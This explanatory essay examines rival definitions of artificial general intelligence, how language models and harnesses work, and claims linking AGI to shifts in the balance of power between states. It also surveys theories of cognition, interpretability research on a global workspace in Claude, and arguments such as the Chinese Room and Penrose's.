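# What artificial general intelligence would require, and why it is tied to the balance of power

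## What is meant by artificial general intelligence, and why is it linked to world power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches human cognitive ability across the whole range of tasks. Cognition covers perceiving, learning, remembering, reasoning and directing one's actions. Narrow AI, by contrast, is competent only in a limited set of tasks. People disagree about how broad and how good a system must be to count as AGI, and about what would prove it. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that its newest model might be AGI or close to it, part of the dispute was about what the term means. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions. Today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

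AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is a clear case of narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and does nothing else. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates it above the world's top scientists at that task. A biologist who uses AlphaFold reads the predicted shape, decides which experiment is worth the money, persuades a funder to pay for it and, if the laboratory closes, can learn to teach school chemistry. An AGI would be a single system with that range, including the ability to learn a job that nobody designed it for.

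The term AGI has been linked with world power since the physicist Mark Gubrud first used it in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud warned that advanced AI and self-replicating factories would make "power balances" shift "dramatically and abruptly". By AGI he meant machines that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" (quoted by Morris and colleagues). According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Goertzel's circle had scientific aims and wanted to revive the hope of building thinking machines after the 1990s, when, he told Musser, people thought you were a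 "nutcase" for mentioning it.

### The rival definitions

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This gives a way to measure AGI, since markets already put a price on work. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no well-defined price. They add that even a capable system shows economic value only once somebody deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. OpenAI has also changed its wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles focus less on AGI and more on the present.

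In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and he stresses the "all". Beyond solving hard equations, the system would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art. Hassabis also includes control of a body at the level of elite athletes. His definition is more demanding than Legg and Goertzel's, which covers only the cognitive tasks that people can *typically* do and so would not require a discovery like general relativity.

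DeepMind's own researchers tried to get round the search for a single threshold. Their "Levels of AGI", the scheme in the paper by Morris and colleagues, separates breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) from performance (how well it does them). The two can come apart completely. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. The scheme therefore has two columns for breadth and a ladder of levels for performance:

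| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems, as of September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
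| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on *most* cognitive tasks, so it may be far better at some and worse at others. The scheme does not consider consciousness or require a body. It rates a system by what it could do, even if no one has deployed it.

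Morris and colleagues use the ladder to show how much the other definitions differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, by which they meant something at level 1. Legg's cognitive tasks fit level 2, and OpenAI's charter fits level 4. Hassabis's version must be at least level 4, since he wants AGI to match the best individuals in every field. Kantrowitz suggested to him that this would be superintelligence, but Hassabis rejected the term because individual humans have done all these things.

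A system's ranking also depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues base their percentiles on adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could beat the median adult in that sample at bookkeeping much more easily than it could beat the median bookkeeper.

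To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a company builds a machine that does the work of accountants, programmers, translators and a few hundred other desk occupations, unsupervised and better than 99 per cent of the people in each. Together, these occupations produce 60 per cent of an economy's value. But the machine cannot learn a new occupation on the job, so the company has to train it afresh for each one, and it has never produced an idea that was new to its field.

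This machine is AGI under OpenAI's charter, but it is not close under Hassabis's definition because it has produced no new physics or art and has no body. "Levels of AGI" would rate its performance as Exceptional, but whether it counts as narrow or general is hard to settle. The general category includes learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for generality, so the machine's range of several hundred occupations may not be enough. If courts and insurers then kept it out of most workplaces, its rating would not change, but its status under the charter would depend on whether "outperform" refers to work it does or work it could do.

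The scheme's division into narrow and general is a known weakness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that Morris and colleagues had made generality a choice between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in steps, one of which is mastery of the majority of human task domains. The imaginary machine would at least have a place on a graded scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) goes further and turns breadth into a score, with ten cognitive components worth 10 per cent each and AGI at 100 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different concern, that no settled procedure governs how to revise the levels or choose the tests, which leaves those decisions with the laboratory that wrote the levels. The paper presents this as a fact about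 governance, without alleging bad faith.

### How a model works

Nearly all the systems in dispute have at their core a large language model (LLM), a neural network made of a long chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Text is converted to numbers before it enters the model, and the model outputs the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary will come next.

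At the start, the weights are random and the guesses worthless. A training program feeds the network a passage of text, compares its guess at the next word with the word the writer used, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody programs in grammar or facts, but guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, and Musser explains that the task as a whole requires considerable knowledge of the world. The method needed more computing power than researchers had until recently. As late as 2006, they found it very hard to train networks with more than two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), according to *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues. Training the largest models at the start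 of 2026 took more than ten billion times as much computation as training the largest in 2010.

After a model has learned to imitate text, reinforcement learning trains it with rewards instead. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the model more likely to produce what it wrote in the successful ones. This suits problems with a clear right answer, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that progress so far has favoured such problems, especially in mathematics and science.

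Inference means running the finished model, whose weights now stay fixed. The model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Since autumn 2024 developers have also let models write out long reasoning before they answer, which brought an immediate jump in performance on many difficult problems. The question, any documents and the model's reasoning must all fit into the context window, which is the amount of text or other input the model can take into account at one time. None of this material remains in the weights after the session ends.

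A model alone only produces output such as text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a manager asks for last month's sales by region. The model writes a command to open a spreadsheet, the harness runs it and adds the spreadsheet's contents to the context window, and the model uses them to write its next command. This repeats until the model writes an answer. A harness can also save notes to a file for later sessions.

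This complicates any definition of AGI, because it has to apply either to the model alone or to the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and partly because people use the whole system. They concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

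### The balance of power and the two claims

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic capability among states. Historians also use the phrase for a policy in which weaker states band together against the strongest, but writers on AGI usually mean the distribution. The balance shifts when some states become able to coerce or resist others in ways they could not before. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. Its makers meant it for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

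Two claims connect AGI with such a shift:

1. AGI requires advances in hardware, in software and in theories of cognition, all three together.
2. Only AGI would shift the balance of power between states. AI that falls short of it would not.

If both are true, AI will not shift the balance of power until someone makes progress on the theory of cognition, however many chips and programmers a state has. Both are strong claims. The first is false if AGI could be built without an advance in one of the three, even if the other two are necessary. Under the second, AGI is necessary for a shift but may not be sufficient, so one clear case of AI short of AGI shifting the balance would refute it, while a state building AGI and gaining no power would not.

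Both claims also depend on how AGI is defined. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that AGI has existed since 2023, it required no further advance, and the second claim is about software already on sale. The claims are worth testing only if AGI means matching the full range of human cognition. Even strategists define it differently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks", whereas the military historian James Lacey, in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), has every cognitive task in mind.

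The first claim usually takes milder forms in public debate. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and planning. Those are mostly matters of software, and he is sure that today's kind of large model will be a key component. According to Hassabis, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, regards such models as a dead end. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. Others expect larger versions of existing methods to suffice, a possibility that Hassabis does not rule out. Strategists often pass over the question. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, much of their interest in AI rests on an unspoken assumption that machines can reproduce biological intelligence at all.

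Lacey comes closest to supporting the second claim outright. He holds that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars, and that this requires a leap from narrow AI to AGI. But he adds that if AGI never arrived, it would make little difference to those planning future conflicts. Others say that AGI would cause a great shift, but not that only AGI could. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects it to totally disrupt strategy and war, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the nation that develops it would probably gain military advantages. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in the introduction to *PLA Daily translation*, an English version of an article from a Chinese army newspaper.

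Pruet and colleagues make the weaker claim that general models "may have the greatest potential" to transform security, while specialized ones are already changing warfare. CNAS doubts that AGI alone would be enough, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and influence. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. If he is right, a state that absorbs narrow AI well could gain more than one that builds AGI and absorbs it badly.

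## What is cognition?

Cognitive scientists can list what cognition does, but they have no agreed theory of how it works. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perceiving, producing speech or movement, attending, learning, remembering, reasoning, monitoring one's own thinking, and the planning and self-restraint that psychologists call executive functions. The other two, solving problems and dealing with people, draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues left out how a brain or a machine does any of this so that they could assess systems of every design. They expect some machines to have cognitive processes that people lack.

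### Marr's three levels

The distinction used here between what a system does and how it does it comes from David Marr, who studied vision. In *Vision* (1982), Marr used a cash register to illustrate three questions about any machine that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and what physical machinery carries out that procedure.

Suppose the register adds 47 and 38. The problem is addition, which mathematicians define by rules. For instance, adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the numbers does not matter. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes, describes the procedure as adding the least significant digits first and carrying if the sum exceeds 9. Here 7 and 8 make 15, so the register keeps the 5 and carries the 1. Then 4, 3 and 1 make 8, which gives 85. The machinery is wires and transistors, though older registers used gears.

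A customer who sees only the 85 cannot tell how the register got there, because an abacus would give the same answer, and so would a person who adds 40 to 47 and takes away 2. Asking for an explanation does not always help. Two French neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it reached the result. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced a sum through one of those models. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, but the model's explanation was that it had carried the one.

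In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) presented an earlier version with four levels, which he called "nearly independent". The problem determines what has to be computed, the hardware limits the available mechanisms, and the choice of procedure depends on both.

Everyone agrees on what problem addition solves, but nobody has stated the problem that cognition as a whole solves nearly as precisely. This is much of the reason there is no agreed theory of cognition. The main accounts started from different problems, such as proving a theorem, recognising a face or catching a ball. They also often explain cognition at different levels, so evidence for one seldom refutes another.

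### Symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the symbolic account its standard form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They described a physical symbol system, a machine that stores expressions made of symbols and transforms them by rules, and claimed that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". On this account, a thought is something like a sentence in the head. The thought that Oslo is north of Berlin might be the expression NORTH(Oslo, Berlin). If the system also holds NORTH(Berlin, Rome) and a rule for chaining such facts, it can derive the new expression NORTH(Oslo, Rome).

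This account explains how a physical object can reason. The rules respond only to the form of the symbols, yet they lead from true statements to other true statements. The account also explains how people can have new thoughts, because the meaning of a complex thought depends on its parts and their arrangement. In an example from *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the meaning of "Mary loves John" depends on what "loves" means but not on what "neighbor" means.

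But the system that worked out the fact about Oslo does not understand what a city is. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If symbols are defined only by other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could refer to things in the world. Whether computation could ever amount to understanding is a larger dispute. The account also did badly with perception, because nobody managed to write rules that could reliably pick out a face in a crowd or a word in a noisy room.

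### Connectionism and the systematicity dispute

Connectionists explain cognition using networks of simple units. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues treated a thought as a pattern of activity across many units, and knowledge as the strengths of the connections between them. Today's language models descend from this work. A network that has learned from thousands of photographs of dogs can recognise a new dog because the new picture produces a similar pattern. If the network loses a few units, it usually still answers, but somewhat less well. Connectionism therefore does well with perception and learning from examples, where the symbolic account does badly.

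It is less good at explaining why a particular network succeeds. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) complained that connectionists tried out designs on computers to see what they would do, and had very little idea what the networks were good for in general. But their main objection was about the structure of thought.

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. The symbolic account predicts it, because both thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and a mind that can assemble one can assemble the other. In a network the two thoughts could be unrelated patterns, and an engineer could train it to have one without the other. If a network can have both, its training may have supplied them, but that does not explain why people never have one without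 the other. Or the network may have formed symbols and rules out of its units, in which case connectionism describes only how thinking is implemented, and the symbolic account is still the correct theory of thinking. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) calls this a "potentially devastating dilemma" for connectionism.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had been building networks with structured representations for years, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. Their reply left open whether an ordinary network could become systematic without built-in structure.

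In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested this in people by teaching 25 participants an invented language. "Dax", "wif" and "lug" stood for a red, a green and a blue circle. Other words were functions. "Fep" tripled the circle before it, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped the items on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. After 14 examples, the participants translated ten new instructions, some of which combined several functions. They followed the rules exactly in 80.7 per cent of cases. Guessing would have produced a correct two-circle answer 2.8 per cent of the time.

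The network was a small transformer, the design behind large language models, with about 1.4 million weights and no symbolic machinery. It was trained on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, it received a few examples and had to translate new instructions. This trained it to learn new languages from examples, which researchers call meta-learning. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested it on the language the people had learned, whose rules they had kept out of the training. It followed the rules in 82.4 per cent of its answers. Where the correct answer was longer than anything in the examples, it scored 77.8 per cent and people scored 72.5 per cent.

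These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating word for word. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni included such mistakes in the training at roughly the rate people make them.

They also tried the method on SCAN, an established test in which a network turns commands such as "walk twice" into actions. A transformer trained in the ordinary way failed on 99.27 per cent of the commands that combined a newly introduced verb with other words. One trained with meta-learning failed on 0.22 per cent. But the meta-trained network was wrong every time on the parts of SCAN and of a similar test, COGS, that required longer outputs or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks the network practised on.

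This refutes the prediction that an ordinary network cannot be systematic, but not the whole argument. As *Explainability Through Systematicity* points out, Fodor also argued that because thought is systematic, whatever carries it must be language-like, and a test of behaviour does not settle that. Lake and Baroni's network is systematic because they trained it to be, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had never denied that training could produce particular abilities. However, the people in the experiment got about a fifth of the answers wrong, so a theory that guarantees perfect systematicity may be explaining something people do not have.

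Special practice may not be necessary. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports similar generalisation in large language models trained only on large amounts of text. The reason is unclear, though one suggestion is that predicting enough varied text amounts to the same kind of practice.

### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing, a perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from its senses. In an influential 1999 model by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, higher areas of the visual system send predictions to lower areas, which send back the difference between the prediction and the actual signal. The brain uses this difference, called the prediction error, to correct its guess. Karl Friston and Andy Clark later extended the idea to action and thought.

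Suppose a woman reaches for a cup at dusk. She remembers leaving it 50 cm away, but her eyes put it at 60 cm, so the prediction error is 10 cm. How much of that error she should accept depends on how reliable her eyes are compared with her memory. Reliability here is 1 divided by the variance, the square of the typical error. If her memory is typically off by 5 cm, its reliability is 1/25, or 0.04. If her eyes are typically off by 10 cm in this light, theirs is 1/100, or 0.01. Then:

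share of the error accepted = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2

new guess = 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52 cm

With a lamp on, her eyes might be off by only 2.5 cm. Their reliability would be 0.16, the share would rise to 0.8 and the guess would be 58 cm. She could also reduce the error by acting, for example by leaning closer. If a large error persisted, higher levels of the system would revise a broader guess, and she would conclude that someone had moved the cup.

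The account handles illusions well. The hollow back of a mask looks like an ordinary face that bulges outwards, because a lifetime of seeing faces makes us strongly expect one. Its weakness is that it can fit nearly any behaviour if a theorist may choose the expectations and reliabilities afterwards. Critics have also asked why a creature that tries to minimise prediction error does not sit in a dark, silent room. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that an animal expects to eat and move about, so the room would soon violate its predictions. But then much of the explanation depends on the animal's expectations, which the rule about reducing error does not determine.

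Large language models also learn from prediction errors, but only during training. In a brain, on this account, the corrections continue through every perception.

### Embodied and enactive cognition

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser found in 1995 that baseball fielders catch a high ball by running so that it appears to travel in a straight line. This brings them to the right place and is simpler than calculating where the ball will land. Supporters of embodied cognition take such cases as their model. They hold that thinking is skilled activity involving a brain, a body and the surroundings, and that much of it needs no internal picture or sentence. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks described robots that moved around an office without building a central map of it.

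Enactive theorists go further. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, argued that a creature brings forth a meaningful world through its actions rather than simply receiving a ready-made one. Later versions of the theory tie this closely to life. Food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium has to keep itself alive, and on this view a system with nothing at stake has little or no cognition.

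Experimental evidence supports the importance of movement. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein attached pairs of kittens to a carousel, so that one kitten in each pair walked while the other rode in a small gondola and saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight, but the passengers learned to do so only after some days of moving freely.

But algebra is very different from guiding a paw by sight. The account is weakest at explaining thoughts about absent or abstract things, such as next year's rent or the largest known prime number, because the surroundings contain nothing to act on. Its defenders can answer that such thinking reuses skills the body learned earlier. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) draws on Brooks to argue that AGI must come from perception, embodiment and grounded reasoning together, and that scale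 alone will not produce it. The kitten experiment supports the need for a body in skills like reaching and walking, but it does not show that every cognitive ability requires one.

### Cognitive architectures

Newell complained in 1973 that psychologists were collecting small theories of separate effects that would never add up to a theory of the mind. A cognitive architecture is meant to avoid this. It is a computer program with a fixed set of memories and processes, and it should be able to perform any task given the relevant knowledge. Newell developed an architecture called Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and John Anderson developed one called ACT-R. In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom set out what such programs had in common, in what is now called the Common Model of Cognition.

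One model of cognition centres on a working memory, which holds whatever the system is currently dealing with. Working memory connects to perception, to movement, to a long-term store of facts and to a long-term store of skills. In this model, a thought is a series of steps of about 50 milliseconds each. At each step, the contents of working memory trigger a rule from the store of skills, and the rule changes those contents. When the system adds 47 and 38, for example, one rule starts a lookup of 7 plus 8 in the store of facts, the lookup returns 15, and another rule writes down the 5 and carries the 1 to the next column.

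ACT-R predicts how easily a fact will come to mind. In the standard version, each past use of a fact contributes 1/√t to its strength, where t is the number of seconds since that use, and the program takes the logarithm of the total. A use 4 seconds ago contributes 0.5, and a use 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1. ACT-R can use these totals to predict how long people will take on a task and where they will make mistakes. Soar adds a way to learn new rules. When it has no rule for what to do next, it treats the gap as a new problem, works out an answer and saves it as a rule.

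The weakness is that researchers usually write the initial rules for each task by hand, so when the program performs like a person, some of the credit may belong to them. The Common Model also leaves emotion and social cognition largely open because its developers found no consensus on them. Social cognition is one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues want an AGI to have.

### A global workspace inside a language model

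Global workspace theory is a more limited proposal about architecture. Bernard Baars suggested in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) that the brain contains many specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. This is the information that people can report, hold in mind and reason with.

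In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence of something similar in a language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) first looked for words that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ready to output, whether or not it did. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how small changes to these numbers would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand passages. This gave them a direction for each word in the vocabulary, which is a pattern of changes that makes the model more likely to output that word. They called the set of states that can be made by combining a few of these directions the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives they averaged.

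Gurnee and colleagues had searched only for representations the model could report, but they found that it also reasoned with them. In one test, they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time.

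The model did much of its work outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model described a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active J-space directions, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, but its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

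These experiments are better evidence than a correlation would be because they change the model's state and observe the effect. *J-Space*, an outside account, also reproduces a small example on an open model. But the method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it does not show how the model combines them. It might find "John", "loves" and "girl" without showing who loves whom, so it cannot settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

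Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the brain version of the theory, call the discovery a landmark. They also list ways Claude differs from the brain. In the brain, loops of activity can sustain a thought, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can extend its thinking only by producing more text. The J-space seems to hold about six coherent ideas at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache have reasons to be partial, since the finding favours their theory and they wrote at Anthropic's invitation, as the company's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains.

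None of this shows that Claude has experiences. Philosophers separate access consciousness, in which information is available for report and reasoning, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a state. Gurnee and colleagues studied access and take no position on experience. Claude's descriptions of itself do little to settle the question. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, Claude described its "stream of consciousness" in flat, mechanical language, but its descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter became just as flat. The J-space seems to support descriptions of experience in general, whether Claude is describing itself or someone else.

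Dehaene and Naccache think that the puzzle of experience will disappear once scientists explain in enough detail how information becomes available. They concede that critics may conclude instead that if Claude has a workspace and plainly has no experience, the theory must be wrong. Both arguments depend on a prior view about whether Claude has experiences, and the experiments do not show whether it does.

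### What each account would have a builder build

The accounts give conflicting advice, especially about what a builder can leave out.

| Account | What to build | What to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol manipulation | a store of structured facts, with rules and a way to search through their consequences | a body, and any resemblance to neurons |
| Connectionism | a large network and a great many examples | hand-written rules |
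| Predictive processing | a layered system that predicts its own inputs and keeps correcting itself while it runs | a sharp division between perceiving and acting |
| Embodied and enactive cognition | a robot that learns by moving and, for enactivists, has to keep itself going | a detailed internal map |
| Cognitive architectures | separate lasting memories for facts and skills, joined by a small working memory | a new design for each task |
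| Global workspace theory | specialised processes that share a small common store | access for every process to everything at once |

Developers already mix several of these approaches. A language model is a connectionist network that learned by prediction, and its harness performs some functions of a cognitive architecture. A builder who believed the enactivists would consider all of that the wrong starting point and spend the money on robots. The workspace in Claude formed during training without anyone at Anthropic designing it, so a builder might reasonably ask whether any of this advice is necessary.

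## Can cognition be built before it is understood?

The workspace in Claude suggests that builders can get some of the machinery of cognition without a theory of it. Critics doubt that all of it can be built this way, for two different reasons. Some philosophers hold that no computer program can have a mind, however good the theory behind it. Some cognitive scientists accept that the mind is a kind of computation but think nobody could find the right one by training a system on examples of human behaviour.

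### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) made the best-known argument against thinking programs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He started from programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story, because Schank had supplied general information about restaurants. Some researchers believed that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

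To test strong AI, he imagined doing the program's job himself. He knows English but no Chinese, and he sits in a room with three piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify characters only by their shapes and specify which ones to hand out in response to others. Unknown to him, one pile contains background facts about restaurants, another contains a story, and the last contains questions about it. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't know that the story involves a hamburger. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

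Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the piles of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, supporters of this reply think the story draws attention to the wrong agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system, and Searle argued that he still would not understand Chinese.

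A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing like each other. The English one connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one only connects one squiggle with the next. In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. But Searle also assumes something these defenders deny, that a man must understand whatever a process in his head understands.

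Intuition may also be a poor guide to a system this large. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. A person doing one of these operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word.

The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. It answers the symbol grounding problem, and supporters of embodied cognition would like it. Searle pointed out that its defenders already concede his main point by adding something to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Defenders of the reply can answer that a word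 may refer to a thing because of the causal link between them, whether or not the man inside the robot knows about the link.

Philosophers have argued about these replies for more than forty years without agreement. Their dispute matters less for AGI, which is defined here by what a system can do. Searle stipulated that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so a company that asked it about the penalty clause in a Chinese contract would get a correct answer. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task.

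People also use "understanding" to mean an ability. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised a solution without understanding it changes the numbers or asks the question in another form. A pupil who lacks this ability will fail the new problem, whereas the man in the room would pass any such test.

### Bishop's prediction and the military planners

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) responds to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who thinks that machines need to reason about cause and effect before they can match people. Bishop argued that causal reasoning will not help because no computation understands anything. He relied partly on the Chinese Room thought experiment, adding that the man in the room could respond correctly to a joke in Chinese but would never find it funny.

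He also used an argument that the mathematician Roger Penrose developed from an idea of the philosopher John Lucas. Some computations never stop. A search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers, for instance, will go on for ever. Suppose a program A contains every sound method that mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers, p and n, A halts only if it has established that computation number p never stops when it runs on the input n. The argument then goes as follows:

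1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is a computation with a single input, so it has a place in the numbered list of such computations. Call its number k.
2. Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same thing as computation k running on the input k.
3. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So if A is sound, the computation never stops.
4. A mathematician can follow these steps and see that it never stops. A cannot report this, because it would have to stop to do so.

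Penrose concludes that no program contains all the methods of human mathematicians. Unlike the Chinese Room, this argument would establish a limit on what machines can do. But the mathematician in step 4 must know that A is sound to know that the computation never stops. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection to arguments of this kind was that a machine can also prove that *if* A is sound, the computation never stops. A program that contained all the methods of human mathematicians would probably be too complicated for anyone to check that it was sound, and then the mathematician would know no more than the machine. Bishop acknowledges the long dispute and quotes the philosopher John Burgess's remark that logicians do not agree on exactly where the fallacy lies.

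He adds his own argument about experience. When a program runs on known inputs, it goes through a fixed sequence of states, and one could pair each state with a reading on a car's mileage counter. He argues that if running the program were enough to produce a feeling, the counter would have that feeling too, and so would a rock. David Chalmers and others have objected that the counter would not respond to different inputs as the program would. Even if his argument works, a machine without feelings might still do a great deal.

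Yet Bishop ended by predicting that machines without genuine understanding will remain unable to carry relevant knowledge seamlessly from one domain to another. The Chinese Room cannot support this prediction about ability, since the room passes every test, and neither can Penrose's argument, which concerns only mathematical proof.

Later systems count against the prediction. In 2023, Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from text and pictures on the web and trained it further on recordings of a robot arm at work. The resulting system, RT-2, could follow instructions that the recordings did not cover. Asked to find something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock. It succeeded in 62 per cent of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. Knowledge from the web had improved the control of an arm, which is transfer between two very different domains.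 But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web and could only apply those in the recordings to new objects.

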